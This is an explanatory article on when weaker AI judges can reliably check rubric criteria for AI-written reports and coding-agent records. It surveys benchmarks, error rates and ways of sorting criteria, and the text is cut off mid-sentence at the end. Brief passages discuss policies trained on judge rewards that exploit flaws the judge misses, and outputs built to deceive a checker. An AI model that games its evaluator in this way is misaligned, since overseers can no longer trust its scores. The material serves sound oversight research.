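# Which evaluation criteria a weaker judge can verify

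## Background: judges, criteria and when checking is easier than doing

Rubric-based evaluation is a way to score long AI-written work against a list of requirements for the task. A second AI model or a person reads the output and decides whether it meets each requirement. Developers use the scores to compare models and, in some cases, as the reward signal when training new ones. The method suits work that no simple program can mark, such as research reports, legal analysis and long explanations. The judge is often less capable than the model that did the work, because running the best available model over thousands of long outputs costs a lot. A weaker judge can still assess some requirements reliably, but not all of them.

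ResearcherBench, a fairly typical case, puts 65 questions about AI research to systems that search the literature and write a report. AI researchers have written a separate list of requirements for each question, about 14 on average. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports from three such systems, which cost roughly $112 with Sonnet and $18 with Flash. Both markers put the three systems in the same order, but they disagreed on 600 of 2,793 paired verdicts. In 452 of those disagreements, Flash accepted what Sonnet rejected. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with Sonnet and 0.77 with Flash.

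No one settled the correct verdicts beforehand, so we can't tell which marker was right. The experiment also doesn't show that Flash is less capable than the systems whose reports it marked. Still, a team using only Flash would have received a full set of verdicts, each with a one-sentence explanation, and no indication that another model disagreed with one in five of them.

### The terms

The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model whose outputs are being evaluated. The *judge* is the model or person that decides whether an output satisfies a requirement. Each requirement is a *criterion*, which an output either meets or fails, and a *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, whose verdicts combine into a score. ResearcherBench divides the total weight of the criteria a report meets by the total weight of all the criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong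 and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about reasoning over long texts. Its four criteria require a discussion of model architecture (weight 0.3), training (0.25), methods applied when the model is in use (0.25) and evaluation (0.2). A report that meets all but the third criterion scores 0.75. If the judge also wrongly rejected the report on architecture, the score would drop to 0.45.

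Sometimes the judge also gets a *reference answer*, a trusted answer or source to compare the output with. To test the judge, researchers need *gold labels*, the verdicts they treat as correct. These usually come from experts or from a program that runs a check. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports with more than 2,500 expert-written criteria, nine expert annotators labeled 303 responses.

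A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless we know who the annotators were. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with those of two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap.

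### Two error rates

A judge can err by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. The *true positive rate* is the share of outputs meeting a criterion that the judge accepts. The *true negative rate* is the share of outputs failing it that the judge rejects. Accepting an output that fails the criterion is *false credit*. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

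A balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. Balanced accuracy is preferable to plain accuracy because a judge can't raise its score by accepting everything when most reports meet the criterion. Suppose nine reports in ten meet some criterion, and the judge accepts every report without reading it. Its accuracy is 90%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because its true positive rate is 100% and its true negative rate is zero.

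Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real example from Meta. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, of which 83 contained one. The first judge missed 20 violations and the second missed 36. The second judge still had the higher plain accuracy, at 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the 917 clean outputs. Its balanced accuracy was lower, at 75% against 81%.

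The two rates also determine how much of a real difference between policies survives the judging. If a share *x* of a policy's outputs meet the criterion, the judge will accept a share

*y* = TPR · *x* + (1 − TNR) · (1 − *x*)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The gap between two policies therefore shrinks by a factor of TPR + TNR − 1. With a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60%, that factor is 0.5, so a 20-point difference in quality appears as a 10-point difference in scores. At chance it is zero, and the best and worst policies look the same. The calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both policies' outputs. That can fail: in *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, a small judge could stand in for a human reviewer on human-written answers but not on model-written ones.

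### Three ways of being weaker

A *weaker judge* knows less, reasons less well or sees less of the evidence than the policy on a given task. Evaluators often choose a judge for its price. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, compared three judges on answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chose the small model o4-mini because it cost less. o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). Evaluators also tend to keep a benchmark's original judge so that scores stay comparable. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on a new research system, still followed the ResearchRubrics setup and used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge.

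A judge that lacks a relevant fact may penalize a true statement as a fabrication. Liu and colleagues examined 52 comparisons of research reports that at least two of three judge models had got wrong. In four of them the judge made this mistake, and in another four it overlooked missing or invented references. Liu and colleagues infer that a judge must be at least as capable as the model that wrote the report, which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few cases. Most of the errors (33 of the 52) occurred because the judges did not have the rubric and weighed the wrong things.

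A judge may also have every relevant fact and still fail to follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguished this problem from missing evidence in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In the mathematics, coding and logic tasks, the judge had the same material as the stronger model, so any gap between them was one of ability. In the reading tasks, only the stronger model could see the article.

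Lack of access means that a judge has too little context or is missing source documents or tools, and it can make even a very capable judge fail. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the error once it had the passages.

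Kumar and colleagues then measured the effect on a collection of claims with human labels. They used three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by about 0.19. Most of the quantitative predictions from the team's theory of these experiments failed, but this comparison does not depend on that theory.

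The judge may also be a person, and people can have all three deficits at once. For example, a reviewer may come from another field, lack the patience for a long derivation and have no time to open forty sources. Kenton and colleagues used models as stand-ins for human judges, but that substitution has limits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used both non-expert people and weaker models as judges, and the difference stated in its title is a reason not to assume that results for a weak model apply directly to people.

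### When checking is easier than doing

A weaker judge can be useful only because checking work is sometimes easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei set out this idea in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. *Verification asymmetry* is a difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and checking it, and either can be harder. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

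AI has reduced the work of writing much faster than the work of checking. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that a model can now produce a complete scientific paper, with figures and citations, in minutes, while reviewing each submission still takes hours.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check in the sense that matters for training AI:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
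- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond passing or failing them.

His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. A research report does poorly on most of his list, because readers disagree about what a good report contains and checking its sources takes far more than a few seconds.

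Preparation can change how much easier checking is than doing. With an answer key, checking a competition mathematics answer is trivial, and with a thorough set of test cases one can check a program without reading it. Someone has to do that work once, and it can then be reused on every later output. A rubric is preparation of this kind, and it takes a lot of work. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a benchmark whose 9,430 criteria took more than 400 hours of expert review. Answer keys also work best where there is one answer. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on single-answer questions. On news summaries, where many texts would be acceptable, a judge with only a correct reference summary did no better than a judge with nothing (0.552 against 0.565).

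### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that checking is not generally easier than doing. Much of the intuition that it is comes from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that many of these problems are harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than doing. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

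*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) extends the point to shopping. In-depth research on almost any household object will usually reveal flaws that the buyer never noticed and would gladly have paid to remove. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and one commenter reports mostly discovering good design decisions instead. But the mechanism applies directly to rubrics, which contain only what their writers thought to look for.

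Commenters mainly reply that the halting example sets too hard a task for the checker, which must handle every possible program, including those built to confuse it. But a customer who ordered a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously stop. On this view, checking is hard when someone may have chosen the object to deceive the checker, because the deceiver needs to hide only one flaw while the checker has to search everywhere. The producer can also make checking easier. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors can be very hard. If the producer hands over the primes, the check is quick.

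The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, though they can much more easily tell whether a possible bug flagged by another model is real. That seems right, but confirming ten reported bugs does not establish that there is no eleventh, and people often want to know whether the code has any security holes at all.

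Sending work back for an explanation only helps if the checker notices that it doesn't understand the work. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that a reviewer can also misread an output and feel sure about it, but expects a good human reviewer to do this only rarely. That assumption is riskier when the judge is a model. Rao and Callison-Burch let their judges answer "cannot assess" but instruct them to do so rarely. Training that rewards whatever the judge accepts can also favor flaws that the judge misses, even if nothing is trying to deceive it.

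Both sides of this exchange mostly talk about whole tasks, which is a mistake because a single task can have some criteria that are easy to check and others that are hard. One of Wei's examples of an easy check is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson can see that the photos load, but can't find out by clicking around whether the site stores passwords safely. The criteria for a research report vary in the same way. Anyone can count its sections at a glance, but checking a citation requires the cited source, and deciding that nothing important is missing requires knowledge of the field.

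It is therefore more useful to assess a judge on each criterion separately. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash marked 32 students' answers to a college chemistry exam question about ionization energies, with human graders' marks as the gold labels. The judge matched the graders on 31 of 32 answers when deciding whether the student said that the fifth electron feels a higher core charge. It matched them on only 5 when deciding whether the student had *partially* explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy, mostly because it gave credit where they had not. The graders apparently reserved that mark for students who had missed the full explanation, a rule missing from the criterion's wording. The judge's accuracy averages about 75% across all eight criteria for the question, but that average doesn't show which criterion it gets wrong.

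## Sorting a rubric by the evidence each criterion needs

Testing a judge on every criterion takes a lot of labeling. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 output-criterion pairs, or roughly 12 minutes per pair. But a careful reader can predict many of a judge's problems from the rubric alone by asking what evidence each criterion needs. The answers show which criteria to give to a program, which need extra material and which need rewriting before anyone tests a judge on them.

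Suppose a city council asks a model whether subsidies for home batteries would reduce peak electricity demand. The council has already run a pilot in 1,200 homes and supplies the data. It wants a report and, in an appendix, a script that reproduces the main estimate. The rubric for this invented task has ten criteria:

1. The report has at most 3,000 words.
2. It has sections headed Summary, Methods, Findings and Limitations.
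3. It states that the pilot covered 1,200 homes.
4. All its figures are correct.
5. Every cited source supports its claim.
6. It contains no false claims.
7. It omits nothing important.
8. The code works.
9. The argument is valid.
10. The tone suits the council.

It is best to split a criterion with several requirements before sorting. Each part of "clear, accurate and well cited" needs different evidence. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also warns that judges often consider only the most prominent part of a compound question. Its method for coding agents replaces "is this work correct?" with separate questions about the specification, the output format and signs of failure in the logs. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%.

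The sorting then consists of six questions, in this order:

1. Can a program decide it?
2. Is the evidence in the output, or must it come from outside?
3. Is the evidence in one place or scattered?
4. Does the criterion require something to be present or absent?
5. Must the judge solve the task to answer?
6. Would competent people agree on the verdict?

If a program can decide the criterion, there is no need to go on to the other questions.

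### Can a program decide it?

A program that counts words gives the same correct answer every time and uses almost no compute. Language models can be bad at judging length. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge the length of answers in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It recognized 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, so it would be a poor choice for enforcing a word limit.

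*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 cases in which a chat answer had to meet one requirement of its instructions. GPT-4o was right 79.0% of the time on style and tone, but only 68.7% on quantities and 61.3% on the order of items. Other judges did much better on order (gpt-oss-120b reached 94.7%), so not all language models have this weakness. Still, letting a model judge quantities or order is a risk that is easy to avoid.

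A program needs an exact standard. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a document is "exactly 20 pages" depends on the font and margins. A program also checks only what someone has specified. It can find the heading "Limitations", but it can't determine whether the text below it discusses any limitations.

The criterion "the code works" is a borderline case. Without tests, a judge has to read the script and work out what it would do, but once someone has written tests, a program can run them.

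### Where is the evidence?

If the evidence is outside the output, a judge that sees only the output can assess only whether it sounds plausible. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window for electronics when the actual policy allows 30 days. No judge can catch this reliably without the policy. Missing evidence affects weaker judges more because they have less background knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues found that supplying the source can help far more than using a better judge.

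A rubric writer can sometimes put the outside evidence into the criterion itself. For example, the judge needs to know the number of homes to apply "States the correct number of homes in the pilot", but only needs to find a matching sentence to apply "States that the pilot covered 1,200 homes". *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires its expert writers to include enough in each criterion for the judge to decide from the criterion and the response alone. It calls criteria that break this rule "implicit facts".

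How much of the output the judge has to search also matters. One sentence can settle whether the report gives the size of the pilot. The judge has to find every citation to decide whether each one supports its claim, and missing one can make the verdict wrong. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a report had to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini-3.1 Pro accepted the report because its stated time frame was right, but missed evidence in the body that fell outside those years. When the evidence is scattered, it helps to have a program or another model list the items first, so that the judge can check them one at a time.

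### Presence and absence

A *presence criterion* requires the output to contain something, such as a specific fact or a warning, so the judge can justify accepting the output by pointing to a passage. An *absence criterion* requires the output to be free of something, such as false claims. No passage can show that an output meets it, and a judge that finds no problem may have missed one.

A judge can check that something is absent without much difficulty when the criterion names it. In Pan and colleagues' tests, four judges were right 71% to 88% of the time on whether an answer left out something the instructions prohibited, and 72% to 87% of the time on whether it included something required. A judge can search for a forbidden product name much as it searches for a required one. A criterion such as "no false claims" is harder to check because it gives the judge no specific claim to look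 for.

"Omits nothing important" is harder still to verify, because an omission, unlike a false claim, leaves no text for a judge to compare with a source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired correct notes of medical consultations with copies containing one error each, and measured how often a judge with the consultation transcript gave the flawed copy a lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Eight judge designs did so at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

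Given one note at a time, none of the eight judges flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. Completeness was therefore a *silently unverifiable criterion* for them, meaning that their verdicts looked ordinary but hardly depended on whether the note was complete. Better outputs may make this worse. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models notice missing text, found that the task was harder when there were fewer omissions, so a judge may be most likely to pass a report with a single serious gap.

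Judges may also not look for omissions unless the rubric tells them to. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on reports about the security flaws of simulated cloud systems, after leaving a known flaw out of some reports. Three Claude models first gave an overall verdict without a rubric, but with a complete inventory of the system. Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that omitted a flaw, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% and Opus 5.5 75%. With six hand-written checks for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed about 96% of the correct ones.

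### Must the judge solve the task?

Aich and colleagues use the criterion "totals are correct" for a task with 30 invoices. A judge that has a list of the right totals only needs to compare numbers. Otherwise, it must add up all 30 invoices itself, and if it could do that reliably, it would not be a weaker judge on this task. Figures in the council's report have the same problem, because someone has to recompute them from the pilot data at least once.

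A judge can sometimes test an answer without working it out. It can substitute a proposed solution into an equation, or notice that a set of shares adds up to 112%. Passing such a test does not always show that the answer is right, because shares that add up to 100% can still all be wrong.

An argument usually has no answer key, so a judge deciding whether it is valid must understand each step and see what would happen if an assumption failed. A weaker judge may understand the wording of every step and still miss one that doesn't follow.

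### Would people agree?

If competent people with the same evidence would disagree, there may be no correct verdict for the judge to find. Evaluators usually combine several people's ratings into one label, which hides the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that this can lead them to choose the wrong judge. Judges chosen this way performed up to 34% worse than those chosen by methods that account for disagreement.

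Agreement between AI judges is a poor substitute for asking people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on seven collections of texts rated on graded scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The gap was very large for essays by language learners. A single human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time, while the three language-model judges matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time. Higher-priced models from the same companies mostly made the same errors.

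The judges usually gave lower grades than people did, perhaps because human raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, writing them down should help. Fox and colleagues saw something similar when pairs of models graded the importance of medical details. Two models without instructions hardly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18), but a different pair with a written guide reached 0.66. Part of the gain may come from using different models and details. Still, a criterion like "omits nothing important" clearly needs an explanation of what "important" means.

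### The example rubric, sorted

The table gives the answers for the council's report. A dash means that a program has made the question unnecessary.

| Criterion | Can a program decide? | Where is the evidence? | Presence or absence? | Must the judge solve the task? | Would people agree? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 3,000 words | Yes | – | – | – | – | Count the words with a program |
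| 2. Required sections | Yes | – | – | – | – | Search for the headings with a program |
| 3. States that the pilot covered 1,200 homes | No, the wording may vary | In the report, one place | Presence | No | Yes | Give it to the judge as written |
| 4. Correct figures | Partly | In the pilot data; figures scattered | Absence of wrong figures | Yes, without an answer key | Yes | Supply the correct values |
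| 5. Citations support their claims | No | In the cited sources; citations scattered | Absence of unsupported citations | No, but it must read the sources | Mostly | Supply the sources and check one citation at a time |
| 6. No false claims | No | Outside; claims scattered | Absence | Often | Mostly | Say which claims to check and against what |
| 7. Nothing important omitted | No | In knowledge of the subject | Absence of gaps | Yes | No | Have an expert list the required points |
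| 8. Code works | Yes, once tests exist | In the result of running it | – | – | – | Write tests and run them |
| 9. Valid argument | No | In the report, scattered | Absence of a faulty step | Yes | Mostly, among experts | Use a stronger judge or an expert |
| 10. Suitable tone | No | In the report, scattered | Both | No | Only with a description | Describe the tone, then test the judge |

Only the criterion about the named fact can go to a weaker judge as written. Most of the others need preparation, which can range from attaching a data file to finding an expert. What a judge can verify also depends on the materials available. For example, if the council had no pilot data to share, even a strong judge couldn't confirm the figures.

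### Comparing the sorting with RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues' set of labeled pairs, RuVerBench, contains 1,615 pairs from research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 pairs are from the records of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens and include every message, command and edit. Two groups of people labeled each pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Eighteen models then judged the same pairs.

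The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for five of them. The first four categories concern reports and the last four concern coding.

| Judge | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts | Task | Planning | Tools | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
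| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.2 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.9 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 59.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

The results for reports broadly fit this sorting. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, is only 3.7 points behind Gemini-3.1 Pro on format, but 11.5 behind on facts and 13.6 behind on logic. A team that tested the small model only on format would expect too much of it on facts and logic. General ability doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because GPT-5.4 scores lower on logic than DeepSeek V4 Flash (87.4) despite ranking above it on reports overall.

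The judges saw only the question and the report, so in the "facts" category they were deciding whether the report stated a required fact, as in criterion 3 of the example. Gemini-3.1 Pro's score of 93.8 does not mean that it can find false claims, as criterion 6 requires. RuVerBench doesn't measure how well judges do when the evidence lies outside the output.

Llama-3.1-8B scores close to chance in every report category. Peng and colleagues replaced any answer they could not read with a random verdict, so the model may have judged badly or may have failed to answer in the required form.

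Most judges did worse on coding, where the evidence is often spread over a long record. To assess tool use, for example, a judge may have to find every tool call, check its settings and see whether the agent acted on the result. GPT-OSS-20B falls to 59.2 on coding, not far above guessing. These results fit the idea that scattered evidence is harder to judge, though coding differs from report writing in many other ways.

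The tool-use scores are also imprecise because the category has only about 92 pairs. If outputs fail as often there as in the coding part overall, about 16 of them fail, and changing the verdict on one of those would move the score by about three points. This imprecision may be why Llama-3.1-8B appears to do as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tool use.

The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding when compared with the final labels. The best models did about as well on reports (94.7) and slightly worse on coding (89.4). However, the comparison favors the human annotators because any label both groups agreed on became the final label.

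When Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts, they found two main types of error. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion. One criterion required a table row about a particular study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a condition of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described the right filter for public code because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

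Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes. On average, the errors of any two overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Some criteria do seem to be hard for all three, though. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, two unrelated judges that were each wrong 7% of the time would overlap by only about 4%. The figures therefore do not quite support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that errors depend more on the judge than on how hard the criterion is. A second judge should still catch many of the first one's errors on criteria like these that have a definite answer, but this seems much less likely for the graded ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch studied.

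RuVerBench has two further limits. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, including one that required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date or a source. They also left out criteria that depended on personal preference or missing outside information, or that combined several conditions. The sorting questions are meant to catch these criteria, so judges will probably do worse on an ordinary rubric that still contains them. The study also wasn't designed to pair weak judges with stronger policies. All 18 judges read the same outputs, and some judges were newer than the models that wrote those outputs.

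### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tried three simple ways to improve a weak judge without changing the criterion, using six models on a fifth of the benchmark.

A strict prompt told the judge to accept a criterion as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Perhaps the instruction corrects judges that accept too much and makes already strict ones less accurate. On reports, its effect was smaller and mostly negative, from −4.0 to +1.0 points. The coding sample has only about 170 pairs, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but it is clear that the same prompt can help one judge and hurt another.

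Putting several criteria into one request saves money, since the judge reads the output only once. On reports, this changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding, every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria in a request, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five. On chat answers, Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, when it explained its reasoning before each verdict, reached 82.2% balanced accuracy with one criterion at a time and 70.4% with the whole list. A weaker judge should therefore get one criterion per request when the evidence is scattered, if the budget allows it.

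Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes. Gains on reports stayed at or below 1.2 points, while on coding the largest was 4.5. Voting can also do harm. If a judge gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of *k* votes (*k* odd) is right equals

P(correct) = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

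Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces random errors. If each vote is independent and has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being correct, the majority is correct 65% of the time with three votes and 73% with nine. With *p* = 0.4, those figures fall to 35% and 27%, so voting reinforces errors that the judge makes consistently.

Over nine runs, GPT-OSS-120B was usually right on 80.2% of the coding criteria and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. More votes brought the larger group close to 100% correct but also removed the occasional right answers in the smaller group. The model's overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

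### Criteria that no judge can apply as written

Some criteria are faulty for any judge, a problem Pan and colleagues ran into when labelling their cases. Four models judged each case, and the cases on which all four agreed became the easy set. Two other models judged the rest, and the researchers dropped any case on which those two disagreed, so the hard set contains only disputes that models could settle. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy still fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard set. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since people agreed with the labels on only 85% of a sample of 160.

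Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types. Most judges did worse than usual when judging whether an answer kept to its topic, completed the task or met a general standard of quality. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clear standards. Three of four judges also fell below their own average on role-playing, where it's hard to say exactly when an answer stops being in character.

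Aich and colleagues give names to such faults in a list of nine called RIFT, which they developed from expert comments on 85 rubrics. Three of the nine correspond closely to the sorting:

- A *subjective* criterion uses a word such as "clear" or "professional" without saying what counts.
- An *ungrounded* criterion requires a check but supplies no answer key, source or procedure. "All facts are true" is one example, because it does not say which facts to check, where to look or what to do when sources conflict.
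- A *non-atomic* criterion combines several requirements without a rule for partial credit.

Models are not good at spotting these faults when simply asked what is wrong with a rubric. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics and made eight damaged versions of each, each with a different fault. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each damaged and undamaged rubric, or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics and none of the 60 ungrounded ones. Missing the ungrounded ones is a serious weakness because an ungrounded criterion can look precise. "Totals are correct" is clear, and the problem appears only when someone asks what the judge will compare the totals with.

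Narrower questions may work better. Roy and colleagues had three models vote on five properties of each criterion, including whether it measures a single behavior and whether a judge can assess it from the available record. But they did not compare those votes with human answers the way Aich and colleagues compared Opus with known faults. A person should probably do the sorting, which is not much work for ten criteria.

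A criterion can pass all six questions and still not belong in the rubric. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus write 12 checks for each simulated cloud system. Many were easy to apply, such as checking whether the report recommended disabling anonymous access, but recommendations were not part of the task. A report had to pass every check, and only about 4% of the correct reports did.

The opposite mistake is to delete a criterion because it looks hard to check. One of Asgari and colleagues' rubrics included the question of whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system's inventory. When they asked a model to review the rubric, it deleted that question as "vague". Before the deletion, the judge caught every report that left out a weakness the rubric's author had not anticipated, but afterwards it caught only 8% to 25% of them. The question worked because the judge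 had the inventory and could go through it item by item.

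## Measuring whether a judge can check a criterion

A team can predict where a weaker judge will fail by sorting the rubric's criteria, but only a test can confirm the prediction. To run the test, the team compares the judge's verdicts with gold labels, as Peng and colleagues did for RuVerBench. The result applies only to the judge, criterion and policy tested, so the team should calculate true positive and true negative rates separately for each criterion.

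### Running the test

The judge needs the same prompt and source material in the test as it will have in use, because the prompt can strongly affect its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that read a few example verdicts before marking answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted 86.0% of the answers in one collection and 83.0% in another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than the human raters. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs. A team that adds examples to the prompt after testing the judge has to test it again.

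The labeled outputs should come from the current policy, on the tasks it will do. The people who label them need the evidence the criterion calls for, such as the cited sources, and should not see the judge's verdicts. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) make this a rule for the expert review they propose in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. Having two people label some of the same outputs also helps show whether they apply the criterion in the same way.

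It is hard to find enough outputs that fail a criterion. If the policy meets the criterion 90% of the time, finding 50 failures takes about 500 labels. At RuVerBench's 12 minutes per label, that is 100 hours for one criterion. The same outputs can be used for every criterion in the rubric, but each criterion needs enough outputs that fail it.

A judge's true negative rate will always come out at 100% if only the outputs it rejected are labeled, because this leaves out every failure it accepted. Rejected outputs should contain a higher share of failures, but a better way to collect failures is to plant errors in good outputs or use failures from other models. These may be easier to spot than the policy's own failures, so their results should be reported separately.

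### High agreement from a judge that checks almost nothing

Suppose a team labels 1,000 outputs and finds that 900 meet a criterion. The judge accepts 99% of those 900 and 95% of the other 100.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the criterion | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Fails the criterion | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the gold labels on 896 of 1,000 outputs, or 89.6%, slightly less than the 90% it would get by accepting everything. It accepts 99% of the outputs that meet the criterion but rejects only 5% of those that don't, so its balanced accuracy is (99% + 5%) / 2 = 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

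The judge gives this policy a score of 98.6%. If the policy got worse and only half its outputs met the criterion, the score would still be 97.0%. The judge's acceptance of a single output is also weak evidence that the output meets the criterion, because it raises the probability only from 90% to 90.4%.

The important measure is how much more often the judge accepts good outputs than bad ones, here 99% − 95% = 4 points. This difference equals TPR + TNR − 1, and the gap the judge measures between two policies is the real gap multiplied by it. Statisticians call it Youden's *J*, and Collot and colleagues recommend it for testing judges.

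A silently unverifiable criterion is therefore one on which the judge's *J* is close to zero. In the example, the 95 wrong acceptances look just like the 891 right ones, and each may come with a sensible explanation. Running the judge again does not reveal the problem. In *Rubricon* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed with each other on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. This shows the judge is stable, but a judge that accepts everything would reach 100%. *Rubricon* also compares its judges with expert labels on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs, which tests whether their verdicts are correct.

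*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The best judges recognized more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Their balanced accuracy was therefore below 63%, and their judgments made the models that wrote the feedback look much more reliable than those models were.

### How many failures are enough?

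Suppose a judge rejects 40 of 50 failing outputs, a true negative rate of 80%. The usual 95% interval is

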